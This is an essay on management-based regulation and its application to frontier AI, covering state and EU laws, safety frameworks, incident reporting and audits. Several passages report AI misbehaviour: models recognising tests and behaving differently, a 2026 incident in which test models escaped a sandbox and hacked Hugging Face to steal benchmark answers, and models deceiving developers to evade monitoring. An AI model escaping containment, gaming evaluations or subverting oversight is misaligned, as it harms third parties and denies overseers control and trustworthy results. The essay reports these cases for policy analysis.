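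It is nearly impossible to tell from the accident record whether the requirement has made such disasters rarer. Suppose an industry has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a new rule halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 82 percent to 90 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the rule worked, and one explosion would not show that it had failed.

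The National Academies committee did not try to assess which countries' rules were most effective, and *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of its study, says systematic research on the question is lacking. The chapter suggests that regulators work with industry to collect data on near misses, events that could have become disasters. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can show whether safety is improving or worsening, but they may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as a legal limit.

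### Who reads the plans

The committee found that management-based rules depend heavily on the regulator's staff. For large US gas transmission pipelines, federal auditors use a 132-page manual that instructs them to interview people and review records until they understand how committed the operator is to complying. For local gas distribution networks, which state agencies inspect, the federal regulator issued an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of which an inspector can answer yes or no. One question is whether the operator has written procedures that include a method of ranking risks, and the truthful answer could be yes even if the method were useless.

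Having inspectors on site does not solve the problem either. The USDA had an inspector at every meat plant it oversaw, but inspectors could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in two of its largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and usually looked at a single product line. In about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspector could check only paperwork.

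Britain and Norway built their offshore oil and gas regulation around staff who could assess an operator's safety plan. Before starting work, the operator has to convince the regulator that the plan rests on rigorous analysis. Both regulators replaced inspectors who worked from checklists with engineers and other specialists, who suggest improvements to the plan and then visit the facility to check that the operator is following it. The committee thought this would be impractical for the United States, which has far more offshore facilities and a less cooperative relationship between regulators and industry. The approach also reduces transparency, because the public cannot read the safety plans.

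Firms also differ in ability. Large pipeline companies tend to like management-based rules because they have risk analysts and want the freedom. Small operators often prefer to be told exactly what to do. Some small chemical firms avoided a planning rule by storing chemicals off-site to get under its threshold, which left some of the chemicals in less safe conditions.

### Trust inside the firm

Even a good plan and a capable inspector may not be enough if the people doing the work do not believe in the plan. In a study of Australian mining companies published in 2009, Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found that head offices could adopt sophisticated safety systems that had little effect at individual mines. Where workers distrusted managers, they tended to see the system as a way to shift blame onto workers, and both sides followed the required steps without much conviction.

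Distrust does particular damage to a management-based rule because the rule relies on the people closest to the hazard to report problems. A worker at the patty plant who expects to lose a bonus for stopping the line has a reason to write down 71°C when the thermometer shows 66°C. The monitoring records then look perfect, and managers don't know there is a problem to correct. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who warned that firms had little reason not to falsify records unless the law protected whistleblowers.

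The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people at a site that had been under OSHA's process safety rule for more than a decade. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that staff had signed off on procedures without carrying them out. Managers had also been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, such as falls, which is a poor indicator of explosion risk.

### Volkswagen's diesel tests

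Companies can also defeat performance standards, which judge them by results and ignore their paperwork, as Volkswagen's diesel cars show. The United States set a precise limit of 0.07 grams per mile on these cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Official tests took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company admitted this in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

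Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. The method worked because Volkswagen had not prepared for it. The EU has since added road tests to its approval process.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal does not show that a management-based rule would have done better. The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which rate companies partly on how they manage environmental and social issues, named Volkswagen the leading carmaker in the same month that it confessed. People willing to write software to cheat a test would presumably also have been willing to write a convincing plan. A regulator that relies on plans therefore still needs some measurements that the firm does not control.

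A fixed test has an additional weakness for AI, because a model might behave differently under test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the cheating software on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between test settings and real use. A law that required a model to refuse 99 percent of a published list of dangerous requests would also give developers a reason to train for that list, and a model that passed could still help somebody who worded a request differently.

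### The case for applying the approach to AI

Coglianese has since argued, with the computer scientist Colton Crum, that management-based regulation suits AI (*Regulating Multifunctionality*, 2025). They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can write a detailed standard for a surgeon's scalpel, or for AI that reads cancer scans, because each has one job. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so no single design requirement will fit. They doubt that performance standards or liability would work well either, because regulators would struggle to monitor so many possible harms and enforce the rules.

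Coglianese and Crum's second argument is about change. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), they object to the popular idea that AI needs guardrails, because a guardrail protects people only along a road that somebody has already mapped. They prefer the image of a leash, which lets a dog explore but requires a person to keep hold of the other end. The leash would be a legal duty on firms to document what their systems are for, identify how they could fail, test and monitor them, and revise the plan as they learn. Firms might also have to red-team their systems, which means having testers deliberately try to make them misbehave.

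Coglianese and Crum illustrate this with the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her, and the human driver was not paying attention. They suggest that a regulator or outside auditor who reviewed the company's plan might have recommended more testing at night. That is plausible, though it's easier to think of the right test after an accident.

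Coglianese and Crum would supplement management duties with specific requirements where officials know exactly what a system should do. Officials could, for example, require chatbots to give details of a crisis line to users who ask how to harm themselves. Coglianese and Crum also expect some firms to comply only superficially, so they consider some form of audit necessary. They would impose stricter duties on riskier systems, such as more frequent monitoring or approval of the firm's plan by the regulator.

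Much of this literature comes from one group of scholars. Coglianese co-wrote the 2003 theory and both AI papers, and he sat on the committee behind the 2018 study. The leash article cites Bennear's pollution study and the juice safety study as evidence that the approach works, so its case for applying the approach to AI depends on how much frontier AI has in common with those industries.

### Where the comparison holds

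Frontier AI clearly meets one of the two conditions in the 2003 theory, that results are hard to measure. It meets the other, that firms differ widely, because the technology changes greatly from one year to the next, and Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a form of variety. The United States has only a handful of frontier developers, and they build their models in broadly similar ways, while OSHA's rule covers more than 25,000 chemical facilities. Because there are so few developers, a regulator could write some specific requirements for them, such as security standards for model weights, in areas where methods change slowly.

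The approach also depends on firms understanding their own hazards. A frontier developer knows more about its models than any official does, but much less than a meat plant knows about bacteria. The plant can set its oven to 71°C because microbiologists have worked out what temperature kills the organisms that make people ill. No comparable science establishes how much help with a pathogen is too much. A developer has to choose that limit largely by judgement, and it loses money if it chooses a strict one. Coglianese and Crum answer that management-based rules are most useful for ill-defined harms, because the rules force firms to define what they are worried about. That seems right, but when a harm is ill-defined, an inspector also finds it much harder to assess a developer's hazard analysis.

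Food regulators could see whether their approach was working because millions of Americans get food poisoning every year. Frontier AI has had no catastrophe of the kind its rules are meant to prevent, so its regulators, like those who oversee oil rigs, can't easily tell from accidents whether their rules work, and they have even fewer past accidents to learn from. The 2026 incidents in which models escaped their test environments are the kind of near miss the National Academies want regulators to collect. That works only if developers report them honestly, which again depends on whether staff feel able to pass on bad news.

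AI developers also have weaker private incentives to be careful than food companies do. A food company that poisons its customers will probably go out of business, which gives it a reason to prevent poisoning, though not a strong enough one. A catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, but its assets would cover only a tiny part of the damage, and the managers who took the risk might have left years earlier. In terms of the 2003 model, the regulator would have to enforce both planning and action, which is the most demanding case.

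A three-year interval between audits may suit a chemical plant whose equipment lasts for decades, but a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in that period. If regulators took as long as the USDA to review plans, the models covered would no longer be on sale by the time of the review. OSHA's rule partly addresses this problem by requiring a firm to update its procedures whenever a process changes. The reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose on decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in ability would work in a similar way.

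An AI developer may be unable to carry out the last step of the cycle, correction. The patty plant can hold back half an hour's production, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch the model off. Once the weights have been published or stolen, the developer cannot switch off the copies and has to rely on the analysis it did beforehand. Hackers also study a developer's controls and look for ways around them, which bacteria in a food plant do not do. Chemical plant security, which Coglianese and Crum list among the uses of management-based rules, is a closer precedent in this respect than food safety.

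AI is easier to regulate than food in one way, because there are so few developers. The committee objected to copying the North Sea system in the United States mainly because there were too many facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept at least two permanent inspectors at each of the country's nuclear power plants, which numbered about 100. Two inspectors at each of ten frontier developers would be 20 people. It would be harder to find 20 who could tell a good hazard analysis from a bad one, which the USDA could not do even with an inspector in every food plant.

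## The practices that frontier AI laws now require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted management-based rules for frontier developers, which require covered developers to plan for the risks of their models much as meat plants plan for bacteria. The three state laws are very similar, while the EU's rules cover more kinds of harm and allow much larger fines.

### What a covered developer must do

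The main document these laws require is a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists what a large developer's framework must describe in Illinois, and California and New York require much the same. The developer must explain how it decides that a model poses a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover incident response and models used only by the developer's own staff.

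The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

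The developer must follow its framework, review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment. Other reports are confidential. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), describes two kinds, reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers send the summaries every three months, and Illinois has copied that duty.

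The EU's AI Act adds only four broad duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to CSIS, companies that sign it must also consider risks that no state law covers, such as large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified people.

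The table draws mainly on CSIS, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* and the National Law Review.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
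| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle safety risks | No provision | As California, plus monthly updates to the employee | General EU whistleblowing law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU figures for fines come from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3 percent fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation equals about 26 minutes of sales. In August 2026, the technology news site The Next Web reported that since August 2 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market. In the states, only the attorney general can sue for state penalties.

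Management-based rules need whistleblower protection because they depend on staff who are willing to report problems. California protects "covered employees", whom Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that someone had switched off a monitoring system might not be protected. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from their bill.

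### The developer writes the standard

None of the state laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

A developer takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. Suppose two developers publish their policies on biological weapons. The first promises not to release a model if, in a controlled trial, novices who use it complete a dangerous laboratory procedure twice as often as novices who have only a search engine. The second promises to consult experts and apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. Both have probably met the duty to publish, since both have described their approach. If the first developer released a model that failed its trial, an attorney general could prove a violation,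 but proving one against the second developer would be hard.

There are still good reasons for this design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Because developers have much of the relevant expertise, the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and has public bodies check their claims. Legislators can use what they learn from this process to write better rules later.

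Companies can update their safety frameworks faster than legislatures can update statutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks, which its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates to 2023. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. A company can add a new risk or test to its framework in weeks, but a statute that listed the required tests in 2023 would have needed amending, and new duties can take a year and a half to begin, as in Illinois.

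This design was also what legislators could get passed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. CSIS observes that the more demanding state bills have failed, while bills that match what companies already do have become law.

The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to find the framework adequate. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with a set of principles for governing AI and concludes that the law makes companies disclose their intentions, whereas the principles call for demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. The EU's Act goes somewhat further by making it a duty in its own right to reduce systemic risk, so in principle the Commission could find a provider at fault for weak safeguards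 even if the provider had fully followed its own plan.

### What companies have done with their frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards were ready. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, collects the reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

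Anthropic also argued in the new version that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Changing*, a blog post by the consultancy Quantilus, the new policy replaces the pause with safety recommendations for the whole industry, a published roadmap of goals and regular risk reports.

The two reasons support different remedies. Karnofsky's is the problem Coglianese and Lazer modelled, in which a firm that must act on a bad finding has a reason not to look for it. A weaker promise may well produce more honest testing, though the results then have fewer consequences. Having an outside body decide whether a model had reached the threshold would also reduce the incentive not to look, and the company could keep its promise to pause. Kaplan's reason, competition, is an argument for binding every developer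 to the same rule. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

Anthropic had made another change shortly before SB 53 took effect. It wrote a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to file as its legal framework, and left the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The new document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This is what we would expect from the incentive in the example of the two developers. Dropping the pause commitment broke no legal duty, because the commitment had never been in the document that the law enforces.

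At the other companies that Gallagher describes, the disputes were mostly about what a framework meant:

- OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) once a model had a "High" cybersecurity rating. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that it admitted might not appear to meet that standard. Its explanation was that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Two outside commentators read the text and found it clear.
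- Google promised new evaluations for any material increase in a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.
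- Elon Musk's company xAI set itself a numerical limit in August 2025, barring any model that lied more than half the time on a test named MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent.

The xAI case is the clearest because the company had published a numerical limit, but it happened before SB 53 took effect. The OpenAI and Google releases came after, but a court would have to settle what an ambiguous framework required, and the model would be on sale long before the court ruled.

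More broadly, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), alleges that over two years each of the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. Gallagher's cases fit that description, although she and ARI both campaign for stricter rules and the companies defend what they did. In a longer proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework and never lower the margin of safety. Developers could then revise their frameworks as long as they still met those standards.

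A company may still hold a model back when no law requires it to. CSIS notes that Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, two months after it dropped the pause commitment, and SB 53 set no safety level that required this. But such restraint depends on the company's own judgement, and a regulator cannot count on it when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

### The Hugging Face breach and the state laws

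The incident in July 2026 was the first serious test of the reporting duties. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

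California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An official from the state's emergency services office told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the hack would not meet the threshold in New York or Illinois either. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury, death or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt.

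The fourth category requires no injury, but three conditions must all hold. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the first two conditions are arguable and the last is the hardest to meet. They also point out that often only an investigation can establish whether a model deceived its developer, yet the purpose of a report is to prompt one. Even a reportable incident would have produced little information, since the law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain description.

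Their remedy is to make developers report security failures and unexpected dangerous abilities before anyone is harmed, and to give officials power to ask for more. OpenAI has moved in the same direction, asking California in August to toughen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

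### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their acts until 2027.

The state has used other powers instead. Reuters reported in February 2026 that Attorney General Rob Bonta had been building an AI accountability programme since early that year, and he has since opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, says that OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with Bonta a year earlier, when it restructured as a company. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each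 model. OpenAI negotiated those terms with an official who could have held up its restructuring, and they may be easier to enforce than a framework it wrote alone. Fifteen states have also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

The EU has gone further under its AI law. In October the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had disclosed that one of its models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

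*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations of the two companies that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the agents escaped. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt it. If those lawyers are right, the EU would have the larger fines and the broader definition of an incident, but its duties would begin too late to cover a model that causes harm before release.

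### Scoring the frameworks

Regulators have done little so far, but several outside groups have graded the companies. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its 2025 index that only three of seven firms had reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The Midas Project graded companies on the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

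Researchers at Oxford, by contrast, found that company frameworks line up well with the EU's code of practice. Both results can hold because a framework can address every topic in the code and still include little detail about what the company will do. An attorney general who checked only whether a framework covered the required topics would miss that difference, as gas network inspectors could with their yes-or-no forms.

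All these scores are based largely on what companies publish, so a developer that tests carefully will score badly if it discloses little, and one with an excellent framework may score well even if its engineers ignore it. The graders also have no record of disasters to check their scores against.

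## How internal practices can be audited

Unlike the groups that grade safety frameworks, an auditor can read a developer's internal records, interview its staff and sometimes run its models. The auditor then reports whether the developer meets a stated standard. Several developers let outsiders try parts of this process in 2026, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.

### One audit from start to finish

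METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. A company whose models help to build their successors could reach dangerous abilities sooner than outsiders expect. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR did the work.

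METR examined only this question and, with no legal standard to apply, checked a claim Anthropic had made. In a report published in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version that expressed more doubt. Its best estimate was slightly below two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the public sentence would have found little to object to.

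METR received internal training data and the test scores of models that Anthropic had not released, and could question the company's researchers about what the figures meant. This access was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline any request. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, and therefore how long unreleased models had been used in research. It did not ask for access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records but did not repeat its tests.

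In its main test, METR compared how fast a composite score from many benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. METR also looked at informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

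Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase in speed to AI, a figure they called subjective.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

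The chair of a House of Commons committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

An earlier METR audit had a more useful follow-up. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was low. METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR reviewed those too. It published both reviews, explained how they differed, and promised to publish again if the final text departed materially from the plan. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the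 evaluators had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor checked directly and how much they took on trust.

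| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
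| 2, moderate | Several months; internal logs, decision records, interviews, and the model with its safeguards off | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; model weights, all records and continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
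| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company complies, even if it has been trying hard to cheat | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of |

At level 1 the auditor relies heavily on what company staff say. At level 2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model it examines is the one customers use. Both levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only levels 3 and 4 aim to catch a company that is lying. Level 4 borrows its methods from arms control.

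Level 2 audits rely on samples, so they can miss skipped safety checks. Suppose a developer made 400 changes to its models and safeguards last year and skipped a required safety check on ten of them. An auditor who examines 40 changes at random has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. If the developer skipped the check only once, the chance of missing it is 90 percent, and that one change may be the dangerous one. A good auditor will look hardest at the riskiest changes instead of choosing purely at random, but has to know which changes those are.

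Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors could already do level 1 audits, and counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first examples. They thought level 2 would be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed falls between levels 1 and 2. It took months and drew on internal data and interviews, as a level 2 audit would, but METR did not run the unreleased models.

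Labels like these would also help with a problem familiar from accounting, where the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, though it covers only large ones. According to the law firm Cooley, from January 1, 2028, a developer must retain an independent third party each year to examine whether it has substantially complied with the act. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and governance, identifies material deviations from the law, and recommends improvements where appropriate.

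Auditors must have suitable expertise, be free of the conflicts of interest that the act specifies, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditing has detailed standards, but hardly any exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what a proper audit involves.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This goes further than Anthropic's reply to the House of Commons, because officials will get the report itself. These disclosure rules also give developers a reason to want a mild report. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep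 communications with lawyers out of court.

As in ordinary company audits, the developer hires and pays the auditor, so it can choose who examines it and replace them the next year.

The auditor would certify that the developer has substantially complied with the act, not that its models are safe. The act sets no minimum level of safety, so the result depends on what the developer promised. Of the two developers in the previous section, one made a measurable promise about a laboratory trial and the other made a vague promise to consult experts. The first developer's auditor can look up the trial result and the release date. The second developer's auditor will find minutes of a meeting with experts and a list of safeguards, and will probably have to report compliance. The second developer could therefore get a better audit result than the first even if its model is more dangerous.

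Anthropic chose to file a thin compliance framework and keep its detailed policy voluntary. If it files a similar document in Illinois, the auditor will measure the company against that document, and the report need not mention breaches of the voluntary policy.

An auditor could also assess whether the framework is good enough. METR did something like this when it judged that the argument in Anthropic's risk report was insufficient, although it had no rule defining a sufficient one. Such a judgement is more useful to the public than a finding of compliance, but competent auditors may disagree about it, and a company can dismiss an unfavourable one as opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against industry best practice as well as their own policies and the law. As more companies publish frameworks and audits, "best practice" may become definite enough to use.

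### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and published the results in 2013.

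About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers did back-checks, repeating some of the measurements shortly after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulate matter, when 59 percent did. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

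A simple calculation shows why the old system failed. Suppose an auditor makes $300,000 a year in profit from one client and would otherwise expect to keep it for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor:

0.5 × 5 × $300,000 = $750,000

If an auditor would lose $750,000 when a client drops it, and a regulator rechecks one audit in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $3.75 million for honest reporting to be more profitable. Under random assignment, the client cannot drop the auditor, so that potential loss is removed and a modest penalty is enough. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

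Rechecking audits and assigning auditors at random are both harder to do in frontier AI. An engineer can check an auditor's smokestack reading by measuring the emissions again. Another team could likewise repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, but it couldn't remeasure an auditor's opinion that a company has a healthy safety culture. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors to draw from, and only a few work on frontier AI.

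Honest auditors can fail too, if they check only what the company shows them. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, certified the quality system of the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for more than a decade. The documents describing that system were in order, but PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under EU law to make unannounced visits or test devices themselves, unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

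Frontier developers have tried different ways of paying outside evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer, which can refuse access the next time if it dislikes a report. Brundage and colleagues propose that funding eventually come from somewhere other than the audited company, and that there be limits on how quickly people can move between developers and auditors.

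### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to many of its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the resident examiners whom bank regulators place in large banks. A month later OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for understanding AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

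| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | On site, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish; OpenAI can request delays |
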